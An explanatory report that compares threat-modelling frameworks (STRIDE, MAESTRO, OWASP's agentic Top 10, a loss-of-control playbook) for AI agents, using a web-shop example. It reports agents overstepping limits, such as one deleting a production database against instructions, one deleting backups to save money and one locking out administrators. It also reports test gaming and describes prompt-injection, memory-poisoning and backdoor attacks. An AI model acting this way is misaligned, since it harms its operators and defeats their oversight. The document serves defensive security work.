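# Threat-modelling frameworks for loss of control and power concentration from AI agents

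## What is a threat model, and what do loss of control, rogue behaviour and power concentration mean?

Threat modelling is a method from computer security for working out what could go wrong with a system before it does. The resulting threat model sets out who or what could cause harm, by what steps, and what would prevent it. Software engineers have used the method since the 1990s on products such as operating systems and online shops. Researchers, AI companies and governments now apply it to AI agents, which are AI models that run in a loop with tools so that they can act towards a goal rather than only answer questions. Much of this work concerns three dangers: people losing control of an agent, an agent acting outside the authority its operator gave it, and a few people using agents to gain power that nobody else can check.

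### Threat modelling on a web shop

Adam Shostack, a security engineer who worked on threat modelling at Microsoft, reduced it to four questions: what are we building, what can go wrong, what will we do about it, and did we do well enough? The example of a small web shop shows how they work.

The shop's engineers draw a diagram of what they are building. A customer's browser sends orders to a web server, the server reads and writes a database, and a payment company collects the money. On the diagram, the engineers mark the assets, meaning the things the shop wants to protect: customer records, money and the ability to trade. They list adversaries who might target these assets, such as a card thief, a spiteful former employee or a customer trying to get goods without paying. They also mark the trust boundaries, the points where data or commands pass between parts that the shop trusts to different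 degrees. The most important boundary here is between the browser and the server, because the customer owns the browser and can make it send anything.

To find what can go wrong, many teams go through STRIDE, a checklist that Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg wrote at Microsoft in 1999. Its letters stand for six kinds of threat:

- Spoofing is pretending to be someone else, as when a thief logs in with a customer's stolen password.
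- Tampering is changing data without permission, as when a buyer edits the price that the browser sends back and pays £1 for a £400 coat.
- Repudiation is denying an action that nobody can prove, as when a customer disowns an order and the shop kept no log.
- Information disclosure is letting data reach the wrong person, as when a flaw in the search box lets a stranger read the customer table.
- Denial of service is stopping the system from working, as when a flood of fake requests shuts real customers out.
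- Elevation of privilege is gaining powers one should not have, as when an ordinary customer account acquires an administrator's right to issue refunds.

The engineers then decide what to do about each threat. They can make the server calculate the price itself, drop a risky feature, leave card storage to the payment company, or accept a threat if fixing it would cost more than the damage. The risk that remains is called residual risk. The engineers test their work by attacking the shop themselves and checking that the drawing still matches the software, and they repeat the whole process whenever the shop changes.

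This method implicitly assumes that harm starts with a person and that the software does what its programmers wrote, including any bugs.

### The same shop with an agent in it

Suppose the owner now hands customer service, refunds and stock orders to an AI agent. At each turn of the loop, the model reads a customer's email, the order history and the results of its own earlier steps, then chooses an action, such as a database query or a refund. Ordinary software carries out the action and returns the result, and the loop continues until the task is finished. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an evidence survey chaired by Yoshua Bengio, lists the abilities involved: acting autonomously, making and executing plans, delegating tasks, using many tools, and reaching goals despite obstacles.

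In the old shop, refunds followed a rule that a programmer had written. With the agent, the model chooses whether to refund, and nobody has written down all the choices it might make. So the drawing has to show what the agent could do, rather than list what the software does. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), written for the research organisation Apollo Research, offers two terms for this. An affordance is a resource or opportunity through which the system can affect the world, such as the shop's payment account. A permission is an authorisation to use an affordance in a given way, such as refunding up to £50.

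An agent of this kind can turn up in three different places in the threat model.

An AI agent can be the target of an attack. The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) lists data poisoning and indirect prompt injection among the risks that set AI apart from other software. Data poisoning means corrupting the data a model learns from. Indirect prompt injection means planting instructions in something the model will read later, such as a complaint email with a line at the bottom telling the agent to refund every order from that address. The model receives the owner's instructions and the stranger's email as one stream of text, so the trust boundary that used to be at the edge of the server now falls within the model's input.

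An AI agent can be a tool for someone else's wrongdoing. For example, a dishonest manager with a valid login tells the agent to search customers' messages for blackmail material, and the agent complies.

The agent can also be the source of the harm, without any attacker or misuse. For example, the owner tells the agent to reduce the number of open complaints, and the agent closes them all unanswered. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this goal misspecification, where the goal given to the system is an imperfect proxy for the intended one. It is one route to misalignment, which means that a system pursues goals that conflict with what its developers or users intend. STRIDE is poorly suited to this case. None of its six headings clearly fits, because the agent used its own login, kept to its permissions and changed only records it had the right to change, and there is no adversary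 to list.

### How bad must it get to count as loss of control?

Writers on the subject roughly agree that loss of control involves an AI system that keeps running while people cannot make it do what they want. They disagree considerably about how bad things must get before the term applies. Usage in older industries does not settle the question. Stix and colleagues found that the phrase can mean an aircraft leaving its intended flight path in aviation, a skid away from the driver's line in the car industry, and unauthorised access to personal data in cybersecurity.

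The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI has one of the broader definitions of loss of control. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the Code as a voluntary tool to help companies comply with the EU's AI Act. As quoted by Stix and colleagues, the Code describes the danger as "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". This definition doesn't require the loss to be permanent, and because it includes the word "reliably", it also covers quite ordinary failures. Stix and colleagues suggest that a model that cheats on a test to get a high score might qualify, since its user could not reliably direct it to do the task.

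The International AI Safety Report defines loss of control much more narrowly. Its 2025 edition required that AI systems operate outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". Stix and colleagues pointed out that this left unclear whether the definition included cases in which people could recover control, but only with great difficulty and expense. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* includes these cases by requiring that regaining control be "either extremely costly or impossible". It treats unintended behaviour by present-day systems separately, as a reliability problem. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), a paper on emergency response, adopts the new definition because it is narrow, and bases its response framework on the distinction between "extremely costly" and "impossible".

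*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) still uses the older phrase about no clear path. The older and newer wordings usually give the same answer, but not always. Suppose people could stop a runaway system by switching off every data centre in a country for a month. The path would be clear but ruinously costly, so this would count as loss of control by the 2026 report's test and arguably not by the Singapore one.

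The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), a bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in the US Senate on 29 September 2025, has one of the most permissive definitions of a loss-of-control scenario. An AI system meets it by doing any one of seven things: behaving contrary to its instructions, deviating from its operators' rules, altering safety constraints without authorisation, operating beyond its intended scope, pursuing goals its operators did not intend, subverting oversight or shutdown, or otherwise behaving unpredictably in a way that harms humanity. Only the last condition mentions harm, so the definition, read literally, includes an agent that answers in French when its user asked for English.

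The bill would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy to collect data on how likely such incidents are. Its low threshold seems less absurd given that purpose, because a low threshold is tolerable for counting early signs. It would be far too low for triggering an emergency response. Stix and colleagues worry that loose definitions lead people to raise false alarms and make the serious threat seem imaginary.

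Two more definitions fall in between. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a report for the think tank RAND, defines loss of control as a situation in which oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), written for the Institute for Security and Technology, defines it as a situation in which the operator can no longer "prevent, constrain, or revert" unwanted outcomes.

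A real event shows how much these definitions differ. In 2025 a coding agent deleted a company's entire production database, the live data its service ran on, after its user had explicitly told it not to change anything. Stix and colleagues use the case to contrast the EU Code with the 2025 edition of the safety report. The other verdicts below follow from the wording of each text.

| Definition | Deciding condition | Does the wiped database count? |
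|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Humans cannot reliably direct, modify or shut down the model | Yes, the user could not reliably direct it |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Any one of seven deviations | Yes, the agent acted against an instruction |
| Somani and colleagues | Oversight fails, with potentially catastrophic consequences | Doubtful: oversight failed, but one company's database is hardly a catastrophe |
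| Tkeshelashvili and colleagues | The operator cannot prevent, constrain or revert the outcome | Not if there was a backup; arguable otherwise |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Regaining control is extremely costly or impossible | No, regaining control was simple |
| *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* | No clear path to regaining control | No, for the same reason |

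The answer about the backup is odd because it makes the classification depend on whether the victim kept one. It treats stopping the agent and undoing what it did as the same problem, though either can fail without the other. An agent that destroys irreplaceable records and then halts on command has done permanent harm, yet its operator never had trouble regaining control. Stix and colleagues use falling dominoes to illustrate the distinction. They are concerned with how hard it is to stop the row mid-fall, and they treat standing the fallen dominoes up again as a separate task.

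The EU Code's wording is probably the most practical of the six for a threat model. A team that plans only for irreversible cases will leave out the recoverable failures that might lead to them, and which it can still learn from. With the Code's wording, a team can include both kinds and record separately how hard each case would be to reverse. Stix and colleagues do something similar when they sort cases into three degrees by severity and persistence.

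### Who holds control afterwards

The definitions also differ on whose control is at stake. The Code refers to humans in general and Tkeshelashvili and colleagues to the operator, while the safety report requires that the system be outside *anyone's* control. If a criminal hijacks the shop's agent and the owner cannot get it back, that is loss of control under the operator-based definition but not under the safety report's, because the criminal controls the agent.

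*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) argues that this kind of muddle arises because most writers never define control. It defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. Control in this sense is always relative to who has it and at what level, so one group can be in control while another in the same situation has lost it. The definition is too broad to be a useful threshold for alarm, since the paper accepts that loss of control in this sense has existed for a long time. But even without the rest of the definition, the three dangers can be told apart by who holds control afterwards.

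Loss of control means that no human controls the agent. An agent is rogue when no authorised human controls it. It acts harmfully outside its authorised scope, whether because of an attacker, a fault or its own goals. Power concentration means that too few humans control the agent. The agent may work perfectly and do what the person in charge wants, but others can no longer check that person.

The question is about the outcome because the cause doesn't reliably show which category a case belongs to. A person's deliberate decision can still lead to a situation in which nobody can control the system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that someone might deliberately design or instruct an AI system to undermine human control, out of malice or because they believe humans should have less control. The *2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* also says that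 loss of control could result from a decision to release a highly autonomous system.

Loss of control and rogue behaviour overlap. An agent that has escaped all human control has also escaped its authorised operator's control, so it is a rogue agent too. But an agent can go rogue without escaping all human control. The agent that wiped the database exceeded its authority, and its user then easily regained control. Loss of control can also happen without a rogue agent. In what the safety report calls passive loss of control, people come to rely on AI for so many decisions that they gradually lose control, although they may have authorised every step. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues draw a similar distinction between loss of control *to* AI and loss of control *of* AI. The Singapore document counts passively ceding control as loss of control, while the safety report mentions it in a footnote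 and concentrates on the active kind.

Some cases belong under two headings because two groups have a claim to control the agents. Suppose the head of an AI company has its agents trained with a secret loyalty, a disposition to serve him that is hidden from others with a legitimate say over them. A government ministry then buys the agents to vet its staff and draft its orders. The ministry would regard them as rogue because they act outside the authority it gave them. For the public, this is also power concentration, since one man now has influence over government that nobody can check. It is not loss of control by the safety report's test, because he controls the agents. The choice of heading affects the remedy. The natural safeguard against a rogue agent is closer monitoring by the company that built it, but in this case the man the agents secretly serve runs that company.

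## How do security frameworks treat a rogue agent?

Security engineers have extended the web-shop method to AI agents in two main ways. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, has adopted a framework called MAESTRO, which splits an agent into layers and lists threats for each. OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of common software flaws, has published the ten risks it considers most serious for agents. Both discuss at length agents hijacked by an attacker, and OWASP's list also has a heading for an agent that goes wrong by itself. Neither has a category for an owner who uses a well-functioning agent to do harm.

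### The seven layers of MAESTRO

Ken Huang, who co-chairs the Alliance's working groups on AI safety, published MAESTRO (Multi-Agent Environment, Security, Threat, Risk and Outcome) in February 2025. In *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework*, Huang (2025) reviewed STRIDE and five similar methods. He found that most gave no guidance on attacks against learning systems, such as data poisoning, and were poorly suited to agents that act unpredictably, influence one another or pursue a goal that nobody intended.

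His remedy was to treat the agent as seven layers and look for threats in each. Applied to the web shop's agent, one threat from each of his lists might look like this:

1. The foundation model is the AI model at the core of the agent. A backdoor, meaning a hidden trigger planted in the model, could make it approve any refund request that contains a certain phrase.
2. Data operations cover the databases and documents that the agent reads. Someone who tampers with the stored returns policy could get the agent to refund coats that customers never sent back.
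3. Agent frameworks are the toolkits that engineers use to build the loop around the model. A library with malicious code in it could give an outsider control of the agent.
4. Deployment and infrastructure are the machines on which the agent runs. An intruder could use them to mine cryptocurrency and leave the agent too slow to be useful.
5. Evaluation and observability cover testing and monitoring. An attacker could feed false records into the monitoring system so that a run of fraudulent refunds looks normal.
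6. Security and compliance cut across all the other layers. Huang assumes that agents do some of this work too, so a thief might design orders that slip past the shop's fraud-checking agent.
7. The agent ecosystem is where the agent meets customers, businesses and other agents. A fraudster's program could pose as a supplier's sales agent and collect the payment for a stock order.

Some threats cross layers. In Huang's example, an attacker breaks into the machines at layer 4 and reaches a running agent. The attacker then puts false data into the agent's store at layer 2, which corrupts the model at layer 1 at its next update. Huang lists five such threats: supply chain attacks, lateral movement (using a foothold in one layer to reach another), privilege escalation, data leakage, and goal misalignment cascades, in which one agent's distorted goal spreads to the agents it works with.

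To use the framework, a team describes its system layer by layer, adapts the lists to it and looks for threats that cross layers. It then ranks all the threats it has found by likelihood and impact, plans defences, and keeps monitoring as the system changes. Few teams seem to complete these steps. In *Applying MAESTRO to Real-World Agentic AI Threat Models*, Leath and Huang (2026) complained that companies already had agents in live use but no threat models for them.

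Huang applied the seven layers again in August 2026, after OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that agents in security tests had broken into other organisations' systems. In *MAESTRO Analysis of OpenAI and Anthropic Agent Hacking Incidents*, Huang (2026) concluded that none of the failures lay inside a single layer. In Anthropic's tests, for example, the prompt told the agent that it had no internet access, but the machine it ran on was connected. Inspected separately, the machine would have shown a routine configuration error and the prompt a factual mistake.

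Huang also found that both companies had switched off layer 6 themselves to measure what the models could do without safeguards. He accepts that reason but thinks they could have lifted the restrictions on the models and kept the monitoring. Since layer 6 cuts across the other layers, removing it took away the backup for all of them.

The analysis also shows a weakness of the layers. Huang finds that both companies' incidents involved all seven, but he attributes Anthropic's to faulty operations and OpenAI's to agents pursuing the wrong goal. A list of affected layers therefore could not distinguish two cases that need quite different remedies. Huang had to work out the causes from the details of each case, and doing this with hindsight is easier than spotting them in advance.

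MAESTRO does not easily accommodate an agent that goes wrong without an attacker. Huang cited misaligned goals as one reason a new framework was needed, but most of the threats he lists begin with an attack. In "agent goal manipulation", for instance, attackers change the agent's goal, and his example of a misalignment cascade starts with poisoned data. Privilege escalation is an exception, because either an attacker or an agent can gain the unauthorised powers.

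A careful team can still use the layers for such cases. *Taking Maestro in Stride*, a guide from the security consultancy Bishop Fox, applies them to an agent that books business flights. Under layer 7, it includes the case where the agent gets the day and month right but books a flight in a later year because it is cheaper. The guide suggests making users state the year and setting firm limits on what the agent may buy.

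### Version 2 and its unfinished review

The Cloud Security Alliance released *MAESTRO v2* (2026) for open peer review on 22 June 2026. The framework has ten layers in three domains, which the Alliance's companion paper, *AI Agents* (2026), sets out. Layers 1 to 3 cover infrastructure, intelligence and knowledge, layers 4 to 7 cover agency, environment and execution, and layers 8 to 10 cover governance and accountability.

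For dealing with rogue agents, version 2 improves on version 1 mainly in safety and oversight. Version 1 had a layer each for monitoring and security, but safety monitoring was a single item in a list of countermeasures. Version 2 has layers for governance, safety, monitoring and identity management that run across the whole system. Together they enforce what the Alliance calls a centralised "Trust Control Plane", so that engineers design the controls in from the start rather than adding them after deployment.

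The Alliance presents the danger as a compromised agent that behaves like a hostile insider, with valid logins and machine speed. The new layers should also help with an agent that misbehaves without having been compromised, since checks on an agent's actions can work whatever the cause. This is a reasonable expectation given the design, but no test has confirmed it yet.

Version 2 may still change. On 21 September 2026 the Cloud Security Alliance still labelled it as open for peer review and gave no closing date. Huang himself used the seven layers of version 1 for his August analysis. A team that needs a settled framework now would be sensible to use version 1 too, and to borrow the idea of a separate safety layer from version 2.

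### OWASP's ten risks

OWASP (2025) released its Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December 2025, after more than a year of work with input from over 100 contributors. The list is organised by what goes wrong, unlike MAESTRO, which is organised by the parts of an agent.

| Code | Risk | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| ASI01 | Agent goal hijack | Hidden instructions redirect the agent, for example to leak data |
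| ASI02 | Tool misuse | The agent does damage with tools it may legitimately use |
| ASI03 | Identity and privilege abuse | Leaked credentials let the agent act far beyond its intended scope |
| ASI04 | Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities | Someone poisons a component that the agent loads while running |
| ASI05 | Unexpected code execution | Plain-language instructions lead the agent to run harmful code |
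| ASI06 | Memory and context poisoning | False memories change the agent's behaviour long afterwards |
| ASI07 | Insecure inter-agent communication | Forged messages misdirect whole groups of agents |
| ASI08 | Cascading failures | A false signal spreads through automated systems and does more harm at each stage |
| ASI09 | Human-agent trust exploitation | A confident explanation misleads a person into approving a harmful action |
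| ASI10 | Rogue agents | The agent is misaligned, conceals things or acts on its own initiative |

The last heading, ASI10, matters most here, and accounts of it differ. Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Agentic AI Top 10 Survival Guide* describes rogue agents as "compromised or malicious" and as insider threats that may collude or copy themselves. Snyk's *Rogue agents*, a training course for developers, uses nearly the same two adjectives. A reader of either might conclude that ASI10 requires an attacker.

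OWASP's own description of ASI10 suggests that it includes agents that go wrong without an attacker. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, in which Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario announced the list on behalf of the team that led it, describes ASI10 as "misalignment, concealment, and self-directed action" and mentions no attacker. Its example is the "Replit meltdown", in which a coding agent on the platform Replit wiped a company's live database, though nobody had hijacked the agent. Definitions of loss of control disagree about whether this same incident counts. The announcement has less authority than the list's formal entry, but its choice of example is hard to explain if ASI10 covers only hijacked agents.

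The accounts also conflict less than they first appear to. SecureFlag's *Rogue Agents Vulnerability in LLM*, another training resource, explains that something like prompt injection might start the problem, but that the category covers what happens once the agent has begun to drift. On that reading, an attack is one of several ways the drift can begin. PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI10* gives examples with and without an attack. In one, an agent keeps sending data out after its operators have removed the poisoned source that set it off. In another, an agent told to minimise costs deletes the company's backups because that is the most effective way to save money.

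The backup example also raises the question of whether an agent can be rogue if it had permission for everything it did. Snyk's definition covers agents that deviate from their "intended function or authorized scope", so deviating from either is enough. The shop agent that closed complaints unanswered kept to its permissions, but this was not its intended function, so it would count as rogue under Snyk's definition. It would not if authorised scope were the only test and the team took scope to mean a list of permissions.

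### What OWASP advises against rogue agents

In May 2026 OWASP published a mapping from its ten risks to AIUC-1, a standard that outside auditors use to certify AI agents. *Threat modeling agentic AI* (Schneider, 2026), a security consultant's guide, goes through the mapping in detail. The mapping links ASI10, the rogue-agent risk, to six requirements as direct safeguards. Four of them are to prevent unauthorised actions by the agent, restrict unsafe tool calls, protect the environment it runs in, and log what it does.

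In the shop, the engineers could meet the first two requirements by building the £50 refund limit into the payment system, where the model cannot override it, and by giving the agent no tool that deletes records. They could run the agent on a separate machine from the customer database and keep the log somewhere the agent can't edit it. An auditor checking the first requirement would want to see the configuration listing the services the agent may reach.

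None of these safeguards depends on knowing why the agent went wrong, which suits a heading that covers every cause. They still may not be enough, and Schneider stresses OWASP's own caveat that the mapping "identifies relevance, not sufficiency".

The first two safeguards also share a gap. Snyk points out that each action of a rogue agent can look reasonable by itself, while the harm comes from the pattern. A refund limit will allow a hundred refunds of £49. The log will record them all, but a person or program has to notice them in time. PointGuard AI sells software that scores agents on their behaviour and can shut down a single agent or a whole group. The company claims its software contains rogue behaviour in milliseconds.

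### Does STRIDE fail for agents?

A dispute about STRIDE also concerns chains of permitted steps. Engineers often apply STRIDE's six headings to one component of a system at a time, and Schneider shows how an office assistant built on an AI model could pass such a review. The mailbox checks who is logging in, the document search filters what it retrieves, only authorised people can reach the model and its instructions, and each tool has a list of permitted uses.

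The assistant can still leak company secrets. Schneider's example is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot that attackers could exploit without the victim clicking on anything. In such an attack, text from outside affects which documents the assistant retrieves. The retrieved text then changes the assistant's plan, and the new plan leads to a tool call that sends data out. Every component works as designed, and nobody breaks a login or alters a program.

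The same thing could happen in the shop. A customer writes, under her own name, that the shop has agreed to refund her orders without a return. The agent saves the claim in her record. A week later she asks for £40 back, and the agent reads the record, takes the claim as fact and pays. The agent has permission to read email, write to customer records, read them again and refund up to £50.

Schneider identifies three problems that a component-by-component review misses. An attacker's text can stay in the system and affect decisions much later, as the false claim does here. One component's output can cause trouble in another. Legitimate functions can also combine to do something illegitimate.

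The reply, which Schneider accepts, is that the fault lies in how engineers apply STRIDE. If they examine the whole path from the incoming text to the final result, STRIDE's categories fit well enough. For example, EchoLeak ends in information disclosure, and the shop's customer gains the power to decide her own refunds, which is elevation of privilege.

Bishop Fox takes a similar position, recommending STRIDE for the system as a whole and MAESTRO for a closer look at the agent. It considers STRIDE adequate for an agent that behaves like an ordinary component, such as one that only looks up approved vendors in an internal database, because replacing that agent with conventional software would barely change the threats. STRIDE works less well for an agent with no fixed role, which can be a program, a store of data and an actor with its own access all at once.

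The reply is sound for hijacked agents, but it adds a lot of work. An agent chooses its own next step, so even a simple one can take many paths, and STRIDE gives no guidance on which to examine. Schneider designed his method largely to solve this problem. He looks for every point where outside text can enter, then follows that text through the agent's planning, tools, memory and messages to other agents. He draws the most dangerous routes as attack trees, diagrams that show which steps an attack needs and where a control could block it. He then uses MAESTRO's layers as a checklist for parts of the system he may have missed.

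Schneider also uses a quicker test, which the programmer Simon Willison calls the lethal trifecta. An agent is in serious danger of leaking data if it can read private information, reads text from untrusted sources and can communicate with the outside world. The shop's agent does all three, since it reads customer records and strangers' emails and then writes replies. The fix is to remove one of the three, for instance by giving the agent that reads complaints access only to the relevant order.

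When an agent misbehaves with no attacker behind it, however, examining the whole path doesn't help engineers classify the problem under STRIDE. They could trace every step that led the shop's agent to close complaints unanswered and still find no STRIDE category that fits, whereas OWASP's list has one, ASI10.

### A test of MAESTRO on one agent

Most of the case for these frameworks rests on argument and worked examples. In one of the few practical trials, described in *Securing Agentic AI*, Zambare, Thanikella and Liu (2025) of Texas Tech University built an agent to monitor a computer network. It captured traffic and measured the network's performance. An AI model looked for signs of attack, explained what it found and suggested or carried out a response, while a live dashboard kept human operators informed.

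The researchers used MAESTRO to list ten threats to this agent. They scored each from 1 (low) to 3 (high) on three factors and multiplied the results:

R = P × I × E

Here R is the risk score, P the likelihood of the threat, I its impact and E its exploitability, meaning how easily an adversary could carry it out. R ranges from 1 to 27. Resource exhaustion, which means overloading the agent until it can't do its work, scored the maximum of 27. Corrupting the agent's step-by-step reasoning scored 18, and poisoning its knowledge base scored 9, the lowest on the list.

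They then tested two attacks. In the first, they replayed recorded traffic from a denial-of-service attack five times at 10,000 packets a second. The dashboard normally updated every seven or eight seconds, but under attack the interval rose to more than 13 seconds. The agent clearly slowed down, but the exact amount is uncertain because the paper's figures partly conflict. One passage gives the normal interval as five to six seconds, and another describes the increase as about thirteenfold.

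In the second, the researchers added 20 false reports of severe attacks to the agent's history file. The agent concluded that it was in a hostile environment and recorded traffic for much longer than usual (a normal recording might last 34 seconds). The resulting files were so large that they slowed its search for real attacks. This shows how one threat, false memories, can lead to another, overload.

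The second result also casts doubt on the scoring. Zambare and colleagues class this attack as knowledge-base poisoning, a threat that scored only 9 because they had rated its exploitability as low. After the test, they described the attack as low-effort and high-impact. With a high exploitability rating, the threat would have scored 27 and tied for first place.

The paper's layer assignments are also inconsistent. It assigns each of its ten threats to a main layer twice, and the two assignments differ for four of them. For example, it places manipulation of the agent's memory in the foundation model layer once and in the agent framework layer the other time. If one team can't place its own threats consistently, two teams are unlikely to agree, so the layers are better suited to reminding engineers which threats to consider than to comparing systems.

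One prototype provides very little evidence. Zambare and colleagues ran their agent on a single machine, and fixed rules rather than the model controlled parts of it. They proposed safeguards, such as isolating the agent's memory and checking its plans before it acts, but didn't test any of them. They also didn't compare MAESTRO with another method. STRIDE would have covered both attacks, since flooding the agent is denial of service and editing its history file is tampering. Because the researchers played the attacker in both tests, the study doesn't show whether MAESTRO helps with an agent that goes wrong without an attacker.

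### What the frameworks leave out

All these frameworks treat the organisation that runs the agent as the defender. Huang's lists contain no threat in which the agent's owner is the adversary. Bishop Fox allows for malicious insiders and reports that some companies start by assuming their own agents are insider threats. But the insider category does not cover the owner, who makes the rules that an insider threat breaks.

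Suppose the shop's owner tells the agent to refuse refunds that the law requires and to search his employees' messages for complaints about him, and the agent does both. It isn't rogue under ASI10, because the owner decides both its intended function and its authorised scope. The safeguards don't help either, because he sets the permissions, receives the logs and decides when to shut the agent down. A central control plane like the one in MAESTRO's second version would make his instructions easier to enforce.

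A playbook for applying the *MAESTRO* framework lists a lack of accountability among the limitations of multi-agent systems. Responsibility for a harmful decision may be spread across the model's provider, the developer of the agent framework, the tool's maker, the company using the agent and the person who gave the instruction. The playbook treats this as a difficulty in tracing responsibility and doesn't cover the possibility that one of these five might be the adversary.

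The frameworks are more useful when the culprit is further up the supply chain. A ministry that buys agents secretly loyal to the head of an AI company could find the danger under layer 1 of MAESTRO, where Huang lists model backdoors. The company's engineers could read the same entry, but it would not prompt them to suspect the head of their own company.

Passive loss of control is also missing. ASI09 covers an agent misleading a person into approving something harmful, but not a company gradually handing its decisions over to agents.

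The frameworks also do little to explain why an agent would go wrong without an attacker, or to estimate how often. ASI10 names misalignment without explaining how it arises. The formula that Zambare and colleagues used doesn't help, because it relies on exploitability, which measures how easily an adversary could carry out a threat, and here there is no adversary. A team would instead need to know the model's propensity, which is how likely it is to behave in a certain way, rather than whether it can. Propensity depends on how developers trained the model and on the situation in which it runs, which a list of attacks on its components doesn't cover.

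## How do frameworks built for loss of control explain its causes?

Two frameworks from late 2025 start from control rather than from an attacker. In the *Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix and colleagues examine what an agent can reach and what would happen if it malfunctioned. In *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) use a method from accident analysis to examine the people and equipment meant to keep an agent within limits. Both frameworks explain how misbehaviour could lead to loss of control, but neither estimates how likely a model is to misbehave.

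### Three degrees of loss of control

Stix and colleagues collected scenarios from 130 works to find out what researchers mean by loss of control. They kept a passage if it explained how an outcome came about and fitted at least one of four published definitions of loss of control, which left 40 scenarios. They then dropped every scenario whose financial cost they couldn't estimate, which left 12.

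They placed these 12 on a graph with two axes. Severity is how many people suffer and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to interrupt the harm, which means both stopping the AI system from doing more and halting the damage it has already set in motion. From the graph they derived three degrees:

- Deviation causes some harm or inconvenience, and people can contain it easily. The coding agent that wiped a company's database belongs here. So does OpenAI's agent Operator, which made a purchase for a user who had only asked it to find the cheapest option.
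- Bounded loss of control causes great damage, but people can eventually contain it, perhaps at great cost. In one scenario, an AI system that protects American computer networks locks out the human administrators. Hospitals and ports slow to a crawl, and engineers struggle to remove the system because it has embedded itself in the backups.
- Strict loss of control is total and permanent, as in human extinction.

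Stix and colleagues draw the line between deviation and bounded loss of control at a loss of about $1.4 billion. That is the $1 billion threshold the US Department of Homeland Security set in 2011 for treating a cyberattack on data as a national-level event, adjusted for inflation. They draw the line between bounded and strict loss of control at existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential.

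To place a scenario, they converted its estimated cost into a position between 0 and 100:

position = 100 × log₁₀(cost in dollars) / log₁₀(550 trillion)

The scale is logarithmic, so each tenfold increase in cost adds about 7 points. The table gives their cost estimates and the positions the formula gives.

| Outcome of the scenario | Estimated cost | Position | Degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI hacks financial systems and steals billions | $3 billion | 64 | Bounded |
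| Email assistant makes people anxious and distrustful | $6.3 billion a year | 66 | Bounded |
| AI causes months of blackouts in the US and EU | $2.3 trillion | 84 | Bounded |
| Military AI escalates a clash between the US and China | $5.5 trillion | 86 | Bounded |
| Security AI locks administrators out of US infrastructure | $13.3 trillion | 89 | Bounded |
| AI helps terrorists cause a pandemic as costly as COVID-19 | $14.4 trillion | 89 | Bounded |
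| Shutting down an AI-run economy causes a depression | $16.7 trillion | 90 | Bounded |
| AI-made virus kills 25–35% of humanity | $120 trillion | 96 | Bounded |
| Human extinction (four scenarios) | $543.5 trillion | 100 | Strict |

The main weakness is that the graph uses one cost estimate for both severity and persistence, so every scenario falls on the diagonal. It can't show a terrible event that people stop within an hour, or a mild one that nobody can stop. Stix and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that they used the same figure twice. They consider severity and persistence close enough to equal in these 12 cases, and they suggest further research on cases where the two differ.

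Cost is also a poor measure of control. In the email scenario, a writing assistant gradually makes its users more anxious, and it takes years for everyone to notice. Stix and colleagues assumed that anxiety disorders among American adults would rise by one percentage point, and multiplied the 2.74 million extra patients by $2,305 in yearly medical costs. The result exceeds $1.4 billion, so the case counts as bounded loss of control. Yet the makers hadn't noticed the harm, and nothing in the story suggests that they were unable to change or withdraw the tool.

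Whether humanity could recover is the most important difference between outcomes at the top of the scale, but the proxy barely reflects it. A virus that kills a quarter to a third of humanity scores only four points below extinction, even though humanity could recover from it.

None of the 12 scenarios has an estimated cost below $1.4 billion, and Stix and colleagues infer that loss of control doesn't include smaller events, such as the AI failures that had occurred by 2025. The inference is weak, because they chose works about the implications of future AI progress, and such works naturally describe large disasters. They also had to price each scenario, which favoured some over others. Extinction is unusually easy to price, as they note, which may be why it accounts for a third of the scenarios.

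The three degrees are still useful terms for distinguishing minor problems from national emergencies. A better graph would plot persistence directly, for example as the time it takes people to stop the system.

### Deployment context, affordances and permissions

Stix and colleagues say that the ideal safeguards would depend on what a model can do (its capabilities) and what it tends to do (its propensities). They set both aside because researchers agree on too little. Researchers have no settled list of the capabilities that loss of control requires. Many include the ability to survive and spread without human help, but disagree about whether that requires a system to copy itself. Nobody knows at what level a capability becomes dangerous, or how several moderate capabilities combine. A later paper, *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026), tries to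 fill part of this gap by examining which combinations of behaviour would show that a system is approaching loss of control.

The Playbook focuses instead on three factors outside the model that an organisation can change now: deployment context, affordances and permissions. Stix and colleagues call this the DAP framework.

An AI system's deployment context is its task and its environment. A system that transcribes archive documents for an army poses a different risk from one that helps the same army choose targets. A context is high-stakes if a malfunction would probably do severe harm and the setting is so complex or fast-moving that one failure could lead to others before people can react. Examples include critical infrastructure, military use and AI research itself.

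The rule for affordances (the agent's means of acting) and permissions (what it may do with them) is to give the agent only what its task requires.

Stix and colleagues use the example of an agent that summarises and answers a user's email. As proposed, it can use the mail system, the calendar, the internet and the user's files. It has permission to read, send and delete messages and download attachments.

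The first step is to remove affordances and permissions the task doesn't need. An email agent, for example, can answer messages without internet access, so it loses that access. It also loses permission to delete messages, because archiving clears the inbox just as well and the user can undo it.

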